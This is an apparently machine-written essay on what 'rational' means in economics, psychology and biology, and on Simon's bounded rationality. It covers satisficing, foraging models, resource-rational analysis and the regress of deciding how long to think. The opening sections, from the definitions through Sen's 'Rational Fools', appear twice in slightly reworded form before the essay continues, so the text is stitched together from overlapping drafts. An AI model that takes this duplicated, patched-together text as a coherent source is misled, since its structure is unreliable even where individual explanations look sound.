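# What "rational" means in economics, psychology and biology, and what natural selection implies for bounded rationality

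## What do economists, psychologists and biologists mean by "rational"?

Rationality is a standard for judging what agents believe and do, but its meaning varies between the sciences that study behaviour. Economists call people rational if their choices are consistent with one another. Psychologists and philosophers judge the reasoning behind a belief or an action. Biologists more often call behaviour "optimal" or "adaptive", and judge it by how well it serves survival and reproduction. These differences matter for the question of what kind of decision-maker natural selection should produce. Humans and other animals decide with limited information, time and computing power, which the economist Herbert Simon called bounded rationality. It is unclear whether selection pushes them towards consistent choices and true beliefs, or only towards rules of thumb that work well enough in their environment.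 A similar question now arises about artificial agents, whose behaviour comes from training.

In a 2006 chapter, the behavioural ecologist Alex Kacelnik concluded that the question of whether animals can be rational has no single answer, because each field means something different by "rational". Economic rationality, which he called E-rationality, is consistency of choice, such that an observer could describe the choices as maximising something. Psychological rationality, which he called PP-rationality because philosophers share this sense with psychologists, means forming beliefs and choosing actions by appropriate reasoning. Biological rationality, or B-rationality, means behaving so as to maximise inclusive fitness (a measure of genetic success, defined below) across a stated set of circumstances. *What to make of intransitive preferences?* (Veit, 2024) and *The roots of rationality*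 (Bhui, Dorst and colleagues) still use his distinction.

### Economics: choices that fit together

Economists judge an agent's rationality by whether its preferences are consistent, not by whether they are wise. Preferences are how the agent ranks the things it might get. The philosopher Daniel Hausman, in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, gives the example of a man who would rather have a side serving of mouse droppings than carrots. Economists object to this preference only if he also prefers being healthy to being ill, because the two preferences are then inconsistent.

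Preferences fit together if they meet a few conditions. Completeness means that, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Independence of irrelevant alternatives means that the preference between two options does not depend on which other options are available. For example, a diner who picks fish over steak should not switch to steak on hearing that the kitchen also has chicken. Real agents, especially animals, often choose differently from one occasion to the next, so researchers also use a condition on probabilities called regularity, which requires that adding an option never make the agent more likely to pick one that was already there. If a bird goes to feeder A on 60% of its visits when only A and B are open, then opening feeder C may lower that percentage but not raise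 it.

Hausman illustrates utility with Jill, who lists her options on lined paper, putting better ones in higher rows and equally good ones in the same row. Every option has a row because her preferences are complete, and no option appears in two rows because they are transitive. Her utilities are any numbers assigned to the rows so that higher rows get higher numbers. These numbers represent only her ranking. A banana has greater utility than an apple because she prefers it, so its greater utility doesn't explain why she chooses it.

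When outcomes depend on chance, ranking them is not enough to choose between acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. The walker most prefers staying dry with free hands, then staying dry while carrying an umbrella, then getting wet. An act's expected utility is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. If the three utilities are 10, 5 and 0, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4 and taking it has 5, so the walker should take it. If they are 8, 4 and 2, the ranking is the same, but leaving it has an expected utility of 4.4 and taking it has 4, so the walker should leave it. Utilities therefore have to represent how much better one outcome is than another.

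In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive such numbers from preferences alone, using lotteries. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), you prefer a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and one in Bangkok to one in Amsterdam. Someone offers you a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam and adjusts the odds until you like the lottery exactly as much as a guaranteed trip to Bangkok. If that happens at a three-in-four chance of Cardiff, then Bangkok gets 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

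For this to work in general, preferences over lotteries must meet two conditions besides completeness and transitivity. Continuity means that such balancing odds always exist. Independence (a different condition from independence of irrelevant alternatives) means that if you like B at least as much as A, you also like a lottery between B and C at least as much as one between A and C at the same odds. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences meet all four conditions exactly when outcomes can be assigned numbers, called utilities, so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The preferences determine these numbers except for the zero point and the unit, which are arbitrary, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

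This theorem derives numbers from an agent's preferences, so the agent need never have calculated anything. The outcomes need not be sums of money or amounts of happiness, and the preferences need not be selfish. For example, a parent who would die for a child can meet every condition. The theorem also doesn't imply that the agent has utilities and probabilities inside it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, an agent that can be represented as maximising expected utility also fits other descriptions, on which it doesn't maximise expected utility.

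The usual argument for satisfying transitivity is the money pump. Suppose Jack prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x, and starts with z. He will pay a small fee to swap z for y, another to swap y for x, and a third to swap x for z, which leaves him with z again and three fees poorer. Veit notes that the argument assumes Jack's preferences stay the same throughout, and that it also relies on the judgement that being exploited is bad. The case for independence is weaker. In a puzzle that the French economist Maurice Allais devised in the 1950s, one of a hundred tickets decides the prize. Many people prefer a sure $2,400 to a gamble in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Removing the $2,400 prize from those 66 tickets in both options leaves a choice between a 34% chance of $2,400 and a 33% chance of $2,500. Many of the same people now choose the chance of $2,500. Only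 a part common to both options has changed, so the two choices together violate independence, yet many people see nothing irrational in them.

Economists judge rationality by people's choices, preferably many choices from overlapping sets of options. In the 1930s Paul Samuelson hoped that economists could rely on choices alone and stop referring to the mind. Mathematically, if a person who picks x when y is available never picks y alone when x is available, an observer can build a complete and transitive ranking from the choices. Hausman thinks that this ranking need not match the person's preferences. His counterexample is Romeo, who takes poison in the tomb when he could have eloped with a living Juliet. A ranking based on that choice would put death above eloping, but Romeo preferred eloping and took the poison because he thought Juliet was dead. Economists can therefore infer utility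 from choices only if they make assumptions about what the chooser believes.

The main weakness of the economic standard is that it rules out very little. Derek Parfit imagined someone who does not care what happens to him on any future Tuesday, and such a person's preferences can be consistent. Even the cycle in Jack's preferences disappears if "x when the alternative is y" and "x when the alternative is z" count as different outcomes. The philosopher John Broome blocks this move by counting two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other, but that requires an account of which preferences are rational, which consistency was supposed to make unnecessary.

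The economist Amartya Sen made a related complaint in *Rational Fools* (1977). In a passage reproduced in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), he observed that economists give a person a single preference ordering and expect it to represent his interests, his welfare, his idea of what ought to happen and his actual choices. A man with no use for these distinctions may never contradict himself, but he "must be a bit of a fool". Sen proposed several rankings for each person: one for narrow self-interest, one that includes sympathy for others, and one for commitments that may go against both. He was objecting to the inference from "she chose it" to "it was good for her", not to the mathematics. In biology, it is similarly tempting to assume that whatever an organism chooses increases its fitness. The converse error is to treat every anomaly in an economic model as a sign that people are irrational.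 *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* questions this habit, I think rightly.

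## What do economists, psychologists and biologists mean by "rational"?

Rationality is a standard for judging what agents believe and do, and the sciences that study behaviour apply it in different senses. Economists call people rational if their choices are consistent with one another. Psychologists and philosophers judge the reasoning behind a belief or an action. Biologists more often call behaviour "optimal" or "adaptive", and judge it by how well it serves survival and reproduction. These differences matter when we ask what kind of decision-maker natural selection should produce. Humans and other animals decide with limited information, time and computing power, which the economist Herbert Simon called bounded rationality. It is not obvious whether selection favours consistent choices and true beliefs in such creatures, or only rules of thumb that work well enough in their environment.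 A similar question now arises about artificial agents, whose behaviour comes from training.

In a 2006 book chapter, the behavioural ecologist Alex Kacelnik concluded that the question of whether animals can be rational has no single answer, because economists, psychologists and biologists mean different things by the word. Economic rationality, which he called E-rationality, is consistency of choice, such that an observer could describe the choices as maximising something. Psychological rationality (PP-rationality), a sense philosophers also use, means forming beliefs and choosing actions by appropriate reasoning. Biological rationality (B-rationality) means behaving so as to maximise inclusive fitness (a measure of genetic success, defined below) across a stated set of circumstances. *What to make of intransitive preferences?* (Veit, 2024) and *The roots of rationality* (Bhui, Dorst and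 colleagues) still use his distinction.

### Economics: choices that fit together

Economists start from preferences, meaning how an agent ranks the things it might get, and do not ask whether the ranking is wise. The philosopher Daniel Hausman, in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, gives the example of a man who prefers a side serving of mouse droppings to carrots. Economists object to that preference only if he also prefers being healthy to being ill, because the two preferences conflict.

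Preferences fit together when they meet a few conditions. Completeness means that, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Independence of irrelevant alternatives means that the preference between two options does not depend on what else is on offer. For example, a diner who picks fish over steak should not switch to steak on hearing that the kitchen also has chicken. Real choosers, especially animals, often vary from one occasion to the next, so researchers also use a condition on probabilities called regularity, which requires that adding an option never make the agent more likely to pick one that was already there. If a bird goes to feeder A on 60% of its visits when only A and B are open, opening feeder C may lower that figure but not raise it.

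Hausman illustrates utility with an example. Jill lists her options on lined paper, with better ones in higher rows and equally good ones in the same row. Because her preferences are complete, every option has a place, and because they are transitive, none appears in two rows. Her utilities are any numbers assigned to the rows so that higher rows get higher numbers. These numbers only represent her ranking, so it would be a mistake to say she chose a banana over an apple because the banana had greater utility, when it has greater utility because she prefers it.

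When outcomes depend on chance, ranking them from best to worst is not enough to determine which act is rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* shows this with a walker who must decide whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Staying dry with free hands is best, staying dry but carrying an umbrella is second, and getting wet is worst. Suppose the utilities are 10, 5 and 0. An act's expected utility is the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability, so leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4, and taking it has 5. With utilities of 8, 4 and 2, the ranking is the same, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 compared with 4. The utilities therefore have to express how much better one outcome is than another.

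John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 how to get such numbers from preferences alone, using lotteries. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), you prefer a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and one in Bangkok to one in Amsterdam. Someone offers you a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam and adjusts the odds until you like the lottery exactly as much as a guaranteed trip to Bangkok. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is three in four, Bangkok gets 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

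For this to work in general, preferences over lotteries must meet two conditions besides completeness and transitivity. Continuity means that some such balancing odds always exist. Independence (a different condition from independence of irrelevant alternatives) means that if you like B at least as much as A, you also like a lottery between B and C at least as much as one between A and C at the same odds. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences meet all four conditions exactly when numbers can be assigned to outcomes so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The preferences determine those numbers except for the zero point and the size of the unit, which are arbitrary, as they are on the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales.

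This theorem derives numbers from preferences, so the agent need not have calculated anything. The outcomes need not be sums of money or amounts of happiness, and the preferences need not be selfish. A parent who would die for a child can meet every condition. The theorem also doesn't show that the agent has utilities and probabilities inside it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, an agent that can be represented as maximising expected utility can also be represented as failing to maximise it.

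The usual argument for meeting the transitivity condition is the money pump. Suppose Jack prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x, and starts out with z. He will pay a small fee to swap z for y, another to swap y for x, and a third to swap x for z, which leaves him with what he started with, minus three fees. Veit notes that critics object to the assumption that Jack's preferences stay the same throughout the trading, and that the argument also depends on the judgement that being exploited is bad.

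Independence is more disputed. In a puzzle that the French economist Maurice Allais devised in the 1950s, a ticket drawn from a hundred decides the prize. Many people prefer a sure $2,400 to a gamble in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Removing the $2,400 on those 66 tickets from both options leaves a choice between a 34% chance of $2,400 and a 33% chance of $2,500, and many people then choose the larger prize. Together, the two choices violate independence because only a part common to both options has changed, yet plenty of people see nothing irrational in them.

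The evidence for economic rationality is choices, preferably many of them from overlapping sets of options. In the 1930s Paul Samuelson hoped that economists could rely on choices alone, without referring to what goes on in the mind. Mathematics gives this idea some support: if a person who picks x when y is available never picks y alone when x is available, an observer can build a complete and transitive ranking from the choices. Hausman denies that this ranking has to match the person's preferences. In his counterexample, Romeo takes poison in the tomb when he could have eloped with Juliet, who is still alive. Judging by the choice alone, an observer would conclude that Romeo preferred death to eloping, when in fact he thought Juliet was dead. An observer can therefore infer utility from choices only by making assumptions about what the chooser believes.

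The main weakness of the economic standard is that it rules out very little. Derek Parfit imagined someone who does not care what happens on any future Tuesday, and such a person can be consistent. Even Jack's preferences stop being cyclic if "x when the alternative is y" and "x when the alternative is z" count as different outcomes. The philosopher John Broome blocks this move by separating two outcomes only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. But that requires an account of which preferences are rational, and consistency was appealing because it seemed to make such an account unnecessary.

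The economist Amartya Sen made a related objection in *Rational Fools* (1977), in a passage reproduced in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006). He observed that economists give a person a single preference ordering and expect it to represent his interests, his welfare, his idea of what ought to happen and his actual choices. Someone who doesn't distinguish between these may be consistent, but he "must be a bit of a fool". Sen proposed several rankings for each person: one for narrow self-interest, one that includes sympathy for others, and one for commitments that may conflict with both. He was objecting to the inference from "she chose it" to "it was good for her", not to the mathematics. The same inference is tempting in biology, with fitness in place of welfare.

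*Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* is about the converse error of treating every anomaly in an economic model as a sign that people are irrational. A model that assumes people are selfish will fail when they give money to strangers, but the givers may be entirely consistent.

### Psychology: good reasoning

To psychologists and philosophers, being rational means being moved by appropriate reasons. If one person takes an umbrella because she has seen the forecast and another because of the number on a passing bus, only the first is rational in this sense. The belief behind the act need not be true. Romeo was wrong that Juliet was dead, but he believed it because of what he saw. Kacelnik's definition emphasizes how people form beliefs. Veit replies that philosophers and psychologists also care about actions, and it makes sense to include both.

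Psychologists also use "rational" to mean consistent with logic and probability theory. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky applied this standard in their research on biases in judgement. In their best-known problem, people read a description of Linda, a bright and outspoken woman who cared about social justice as a student. Most then rated it more probable that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. This violates probability theory, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

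Reasoning can have the correct formal structure without being based on good reasons. A student who copies out a valid proof without understanding it conforms to logic but has not grasped the reasons for the conclusion. Someone who is 90% sure that the earth is flat and 10% sure that it is not satisfies the probability calculus while ignoring nearly all the evidence. Bhui and colleagues distinguish coherence, which is agreement among a person's judgements, from correspondence, which is agreement with the facts. Beliefs can be coherent and still be wildly inaccurate, although perfectly accurate beliefs would have to be coherent.

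A researcher can test for coherence by collecting stated judgements and checking them against the calculus. Even then, the result depends on the set-up. According to Bhui and colleagues, errors are larger when people meet a problem once, in words, and smaller when they can practise and get feedback. Finding out whether someone acted on good reasons is harder. A researcher can change the evidence and see whether the belief changes with it, or ask the person. But people are prone to rationalise, crediting themselves afterwards with beliefs and desires that played no part, and animals cannot answer at all. The main weakness of the psychological standard is that it depends on this hidden process. "Irrational" is the wrong word for an act that does not come from reasoning, such as a knee-jerk, because the criteria do not apply to it. Some writers call such acts "arational" instead.

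### Biology: effects on fitness

Fitness is success in leaving copies of one's genes, relative to others in the population. Inclusive fitness also counts an individual's effects on the reproduction of its relatives, weighting each effect by relatedness, which is roughly the share of genes that two individuals have in common through recent descent. In a species like ours, that share is 1/2 for a parent and its offspring and 1/4 for an aunt and her full sister's child. Only the difference that the individual's own behaviour makes is counted, so nieces who would have lived anyway add nothing to an animal's inclusive fitness.

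An organism does not need a mind to be rational in the biological sense. A plant can meet the standard by how it divides its sugars between roots and leaves, because the standard applies to behaviour regardless of the process that produces it.

Fitness can be measured independently of an animal's preferences. A field worker can count how many of a bird's young survive to breed without watching the bird choose, and can then ask whether its choices raised the count, which they may not have. Utility has no such independent measure because it is derived from preferences, so a consistent chooser with true beliefs maximises her utility by construction. The claim that animals maximise their fitness is therefore easier to prove wrong than the claim that people maximise their utility, and more informative.

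Fitness is hard to measure in practice because lifetimes are long and luck affects the outcome. An animal killed by lightning may have behaved as well as a neighbour that survived, so a behaviour has to be judged by its average results. Biologists often use a proxy such as energy gained per hour, and their conclusions are then only as reliable as the link between the proxy and fitness.

The greater weakness is the phrase "across a stated set of circumstances", because the choice of circumstances largely determines whether a behaviour counts as rational. A strong taste for sugar may have served fitness when ripe fruit was scarce and may harm it where sweets are easy to buy. Bhui and colleagues mention a similar lingering worry, that without clear constraints a researcher could explain anything as optimal in some form.

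Berg and Gigerenzer (2006), in *Peacemaking among inconsistent rationalities?*, credit Kacelnik and two co-authors with showing that the economists' consistency axioms are neither necessary nor sufficient for adaptive behaviour. An animal that always prefers less food to more, for example, satisfies transitivity but will starve, so consistency is not sufficient.

### One case under each standard

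If a mother turns her own fat into milk for her infant in a lean season, an economist can't tell from that act alone whether she is rational. If she also chooses nursing over resting, resting over foraging, and nursing over foraging, her choices so far are consistent, and her utility function simply ranks the infant's milk above her own reserves. Her choices would be inconsistent if, for example, she nursed when the only alternative was resting, but rested when a barren feeding patch was added as a third option.

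In psychology, whether an act is rational depends on the reasoning behind it. A woman who nurses her baby because she knows it needs the milk, and who has considered how much she can spare, acts for good reasons. A woman who nurses just as much because a horoscope told her to does not, even though her baby does equally well. If the mother is a seal whose hormones control her milk flow, there may be no reasoning to assess.

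A biologist needs numbers to judge the choice, and the ones here are invented. Suppose that if a mother keeps nursing, her infant's chance of living to breed rises from 0.3 to 0.7, a gain of 0.4 offspring, but her own chance of surviving to the next season drops from 0.9 to 0.8. If a surviving mother can expect to rear two more young to breeding age, she loses 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 future offspring, so she does better to keep nursing. If she is already thin and her survival would drop to 0.6, she loses 0.6 and does better to wean. If the infant is her full sister's, the gain and loss must be weighted by relatedness. The gain is then 0.4 × 1/4 = 0.1 and the loss, in her own future young, is 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.1, so she breaks even. If she nurses an unrelated adopted infant, she loses by this measure, even if her choices are consistent and her reasons are good.

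| Standard | Object of judgement | Evidence | Verdict on the mother |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | Consistency of choices | Her picks from different sets of options | Rational if her ranking holds steady; one act cannot show it |
| Psychological | Reasoning behind the act | What she believed and why | Rational if good reasons moved her; no verdict if she did not reason |
| Biological | Effect on inclusive fitness | Survival and breeding, with and without the act | Rational if the cost is 0.2 offspring; not if it is 0.6 |

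### Is one standard fundamental?

Economists' models of consistent choice describe human thinking poorly, but some economists argue that natural selection may have made people behave as if they were maximising, in which case fitness could provide a biological basis for utility. Veit doubts this argument, because humans and other animals often violate the economic axioms and because maximising fitness does not always require transitive choices. The economist Viktor Vanberg would give biology a larger role. He treats rationality as a property of evolved programmes for solving problems, which makes adaptedness primary and removes consistency from the definition.

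Others define rationality quite differently. Gary Becker wrote in 1962 that more or less everyone equates rational behaviour with consistent maximisation, although *Three concepts of rationality* finds that economists are far from agreed on what the word means. Sen later described rationality as subjecting one's choices, goals and values to reasoned scrutiny. DesRoches and Wells, in *Pluralism about rationality in economics*, take Becker, Vanberg and Sen as their examples and argue that the dispute is about which questions deserve study. Becker wanted to predict how markets respond to change, and what shoppers think hardly matters for that. Vanberg wanted to know where human problem-solving comes from, and Sen wanted to understand people as responsible agents. Each concept suits its own question, and being unsuited to the others doesn't make it a failure.

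Veit is also a pluralist, though he sees some promise in the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance as a unifying idea. Taking that stance means attributing beliefs and desires to any system, such as a person or an animal, whose behaviour one can predict by doing so.

Pluralism is persuasive about definitions, but it fits less well with the use of rationality to give advice. Hausman compares intransitive preferences to mistakes in arithmetic, which are common but do not make the rules of arithmetic any less valid. If he is right, transitivity applies to anyone who wants to choose well, whatever a researcher is studying. Pluralism also cannot settle whether meeting one standard of rationality makes meeting another more likely. The inference "selection shaped our minds, so we must be rational" starts from biological rationality and usually concludes that we are rational in the economic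 or psychological sense. Whether that inference holds depends on how selection affects choices and beliefs.

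## What is bounded rationality, and what sets the bounds?

To maximise expected utility by calculation, an organism would have to know every option open to it and assign a value and a probability to every outcome. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon saw no evidence that even people do these calculations when a choice is at all complex, though he allowed that the unconscious might be better at them than the conscious mind. He wanted a standard of rational behaviour that suits the information and computing power organisms actually have. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, he introduced the term in 1957 as shorthand for that proposal.

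*What Can Deep Neural Networks Teach Us About Embodied Bounded Rationality* lists three limits that Simon named: uncertainty about what will follow from a decision, incomplete knowledge of the alternatives, and computations too complex to carry out. Simon thought these limits tend to merge, and used chess as his example. Chess has no dice and no hidden pieces, so a player with unlimited computing power would face no uncertainty. A human player is uncertain only because she cannot work out where each move leads. In the 1955 paper, Simon estimated that eight moves by each side from a middle-game position allow about 10²⁴ variations. When he looked only for a move that led to a clearly won position, he needed to examine fewer than 100.

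Some of the bounds lie inside the organism. Simon treated an animal's computing capacity, like its top speed, as a fixed limit on its decisions. He and Allen Newell later compared the limits of the mind and the structure of the task to the two blades of a pair of scissors, in a passage that *Embodying Bounded Rationality* quotes. A researcher who knows only the mind's limits or only the task's structure cannot predict what the agent will do.

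### Satisficing

Simon's alternative to maximising was to take the first option that meets a set standard, the agent's aspiration level. He later called this satisficing. In his main example, someone selling a house decides that $15,000 is acceptable and takes the first offer that reaches it. An offer of $25,000 is better than one of $16,000, even if both are satisfactory, but Simon argued that the seller may never have both to choose from. Offers often come one at a time, and she has to answer each before she sees the next.

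Satisficing also helps when options differ in ways that have no common measure. A person comparing jobs by salary, climate and prestige may not know how much salary a better climate is worth. She can still set a minimum for each and take the first job that meets all three. She can therefore choose sensibly without complete preferences, the first of the economists' conditions.

The method can lead someone to choose a worse option, as Thorstad (2022) shows in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* with the example of a traveller booking a hotel. She wants a room under $150, within five miles of her conference, with three stars and breakfast. She treats a $149 room and a $100 room alike, ignores anything not on her list, and doesn't let a strength on one criterion make up for a shortfall on another. She may therefore reject an excellent $100 room six miles away and end up in a barely adequate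 one at the top of her price range. If someone pointed this out, she would probably change her mind.

Simon suggested that the aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce, so a seller who gets no acceptable offers eventually lowers her price. An agent can also respond to failure by looking for options it had not considered. Simon called an organism more persistent if it relies more on searching than on lowering its aspirations. He thought it usually could not work out how persistent to be, because it does not know what further search will require.

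### An organism looking for food

In *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment* (1956), Simon shifted his focus from the chooser to its environment. *How the threat of losses makes people explore more than the promise of gains* describes his model organism, whose only goal is to eat. It needs a minimum amount of energy to survive, can store a limited amount, and rests once it has enough. When its energy runs low, it explores, for example along branching paths, until it finds food.

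The organism's chance of eating in time depends on the proportion p of junctions that have food, the number d of paths leading on from each junction, the number v of moves ahead that it can see, and the number m of moves it can make on its reserves. Suppose that food is placed at random, that paths never rejoin, and that the organism starts with no food in sight. Each move brings n = dᵛ new junctions into view, all v moves ahead, because every path splits into d at each junction. The chance that all of them are empty is (1 − p)ⁿ. Food at the edge of sight is still v moves away, so the organism must spot it within its first k = m − v moves. Its chance of starving is therefore (1 − p)ⁿᵏ.

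In an example with invented numbers, one junction in 1,000 has food, four paths lead on from each junction, and the organism sees three moves ahead and has reserves for 63 moves. Each move then reveals 64 new junctions and gives a 6% chance of spotting food. The chance of starving during one search is 2.1%, so only about 11% of such organisms would survive 100 searches. Reserves for 83 moves would cut the risk per search to 0.6%. With the original reserves, seeing one move further would cut it to about 1 in 3.7 million, because each move would reveal 256 junctions. A change in the environment alone can also reduce the risk. With twice as much food it is about 1 in 2,200, and with five paths from each junction it is about 1 in 1,800.

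The organism needs no utility function to do this. If it sees food, it walks there. If it sees none, it takes any path, since the unexplored paths all look alike. It never compares two meals or estimates p. It would not necessarily need a utility function even if it had a second need, such as water. It could look for whichever it was closer to running out of, and if its stores lasted much longer than a typical search, it would never have to decide how much water a meal is worth. An observer could still describe it as maximising utility, because any consistent chooser can be described that way.

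Simon later used the same maze in a short story, *The Apple*, reproduced in Club Troppo's *A short story by Herbert Simon* (2020). Hugo lives in a castle of windowless rooms, each with four or five glass exit doors through which he can see five or six rooms ahead. A few rooms have a table with food. At first he eats whatever he finds and spends about three hours a day searching. Then he starts to prefer French bread to rye, acquires a taste for olives, and avoids rooms whose murals he dislikes. Before long he is scoring foods at 10 or 15 points each, planning menus from a notebook, walking twenty or thirty miles a day and losing weight. The castle has as much food as before, but finding a meal has become hard because Hugo will accept so much less of it.

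### Three readings of the term

Many economists understand bounded rationality as optimisation under constraints, a view that George Stigler's 1961 work on search costs helped popularise. A shopper who stops comparing prices once another visit would cost more than it saves is still maximising when the cost of search is included. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this reading fits Milton Friedman's view that an economic model only has to predict behaviour, and so can treat people "as if" they had solved a problem they never thought about.

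Psychologists who study biases, and the behavioural economists who draw on their work, often use "bounded rationality" to mean deviation from a norm such as probability theory or expected utility. Daniel Kahneman called his 2002 Nobel lecture *Maps of Bounded Rationality*. In this sense, the common mistake about Linda the bank teller is evidence of one of the bounds.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues study which simple rules people and other animals use, and in which environments each rule works. They call the fit between a rule and its environment ecological rationality. One of their examples is a scout ant judging whether a crack in a rock is big enough for its colony. The ant wanders over the floor leaving a scent trail, then comes back, wanders again and counts how often it crosses the trail. More crossings mean a smaller floor.

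Gigerenzer (2021), in *Embodied Heuristics*, argues that Simon wanted to know how organisms decide when the conditions for applying rational choice theory are absent. He rejects two other interpretations of bounded rationality, as optimisation under constraints and as deviation from a norm. They contradict each other, since boundedly rational people are rational on the first and irrational on the second, yet both keep rational choice theory as the benchmark for all behaviour. Leonard Savage, who did much to establish the theory as a norm, had restricted it to "small worlds", in which the agent knows every possible state and its consequences. A lottery is a small world, but planning a picnic is not, because something unforeseen may happen.

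Gigerenzer is right about deviation from a norm, which Simon's 1955 paper hardly discusses. His case against optimisation under constraints is less clear-cut. Simon wrote in that paper that "the behaving organism does not in general know these costs", and an agent that does not know the cost of searching cannot weigh it against the benefit. But an appendix to the same paper calculates the best acceptance price for a seller who knows how offers are distributed. Simon also kept expected utility as the ideal in his early work, and in 1957 he described people as satisficing because they "have not the wits to maximize". The optimising reading therefore builds on one part of his work and leaves out his doubts about whether real agents have the information that optimising requires.

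### The best procedure for a given machine

The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian defined the optimising reading of bounded rationality precisely in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). An agent has bounded optimality if no other program that its machine could run would do better, on average, in the environments it faces. They compared programs instead of actions. In a chess game with a clock, a program that needs a thousand years to find the perfect move would lose on time, so a cruder program that moves in time may be the best the machine can run.

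In psychology, Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths developed the same idea in *Resource-Rational Analysis* (2020). With H as the set of procedures that the agent's hardware can run, the best procedure is

the h in H that maximises E[u(h) − c(h)],

where u(h) is the value of the action that procedure h leads to, c(h) is the cost of the computation, and E is the average over the situations the agent meets. A researcher first specifies the problem that some part of the mind solves, then proposes a set of procedures the brain could use and what they cost. She works out which of them is best, compares its predictions with what people do, and revises her assumptions if they disagree. The results depend heavily on the assumed costs. A researcher who could adjust the costs freely could make almost any behaviour look optimal, so she needs evidence for them that does not come from the behaviour she is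 explaining.

A further question is whether the limits of computation should change what counts as rational, or only what an agent can manage. Pothos and Pleskac (2022) raise it in *Rethinking Rationality* with cases such as medical diagnosis, where patients want the best possible decision, not just an adequate one. Simon later answered that behaviour is procedurally rational if it results from appropriate deliberation. Thorstad disagrees, and thinks the procedure and the act should be judged separately. He uses a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many intelligent people answer that the ball costs ten cents, when it costs five. It may be reasonable to rely on quick reasoning in most cases, because checking everything would take too long, but that does not make "ten cents" a rational belief. Likewise, the hotel guest can have a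 sensible way of booking rooms and still book the wrong one.

Satisficing and optimising can coincide, as in this simple search. An agent looks at offers one at a time, each equally likely to be worth anything between 0 and 1. It may look as often as it likes, but each look reduces its payoff by 0.02. Suppose it has an offer worth t. Another look will produce something better with probability 1 − t, and the improvement will then average (1 − t)/2, so one more look brings an average gain of (1 − t)²/2. The agent should continue only while this gain exceeds 0.02. The two are equal when (1 − t)² = 0.04, which gives t = 1 − √0.04 = 0.8. The best possible rule is therefore to satisfice by accepting the first offer above 0.8.

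Other thresholds do worse:

| Threshold | Average number of looks | Average offer accepted | Total cost of looking | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.71 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 0.85 | 0.07 | 0.78 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.58 |

The net result at the best threshold equals the threshold itself. Simon proved a similar result for the house seller, whose best acceptance price on any day is what she can expect to get by waiting. He also noticed that setting this price takes much more information than using it, because the seller needs to know the probabilities of all future offers to set it, but then only has to compare each offer with one number. So satisficing can be optimal, but only for an agent whose threshold is already right, and finding that threshold requires the kind of calculation that satisficing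 was meant to avoid.

### Deciding how long to think

An agent could try to calculate its threshold anyway and count that calculation as another cost. Savage wondered whether standard theory could allow for the cost of thinking, but suspected that the attempt would lead to paradox. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he imagined a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. Standard theory requires her to know the digit, since it follows logically from what she already knows, even if computing it would cost more than she could win.

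Thorstad illustrates the difficulty with the example of someone deciding how much to save for retirement. Because thinking takes time and effort, she should first decide how to think about it. But choosing a way of thinking also takes thought, so she should decide how to make that choice, and so on without end. Each further level takes more effort to work through and soon brings less benefit.

Some theorists have tried to deal with the regress mathematically. Barton Lipman modeled the limit of the series of problems, which includes every level of deliberation, and asked what would be best there. Philippe Mongin looked for a level beyond which further deliberation always leads to the same action. He found that such a level exists only if the agent would do the same thing whatever the state of the world, which usually means ignoring evidence. The philosopher Jon Elster proposed that the agent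 should stop at some level and satisfice. Thorstad objects that a satisficer still needs an aspiration level, a way of adjusting it and an order in which to examine options, and can deliberate about all three. In his own view, each level of deliberation is a separate problem with its own best answer, and people probably face only the first few.

These replies all assume that the agent picks its own procedure. Another proposal is that natural selection and learning determine the procedure instead. Simon hinted at this in a footnote about judging an organism by "the survival value of its choice mechanism". In the search above, if animals inherit different thresholds and the animals with better net results leave more offspring, thresholds near 0.8 will spread. After enough generations, most of the animals will search in nearly the best way without ever having thought about how long to search.

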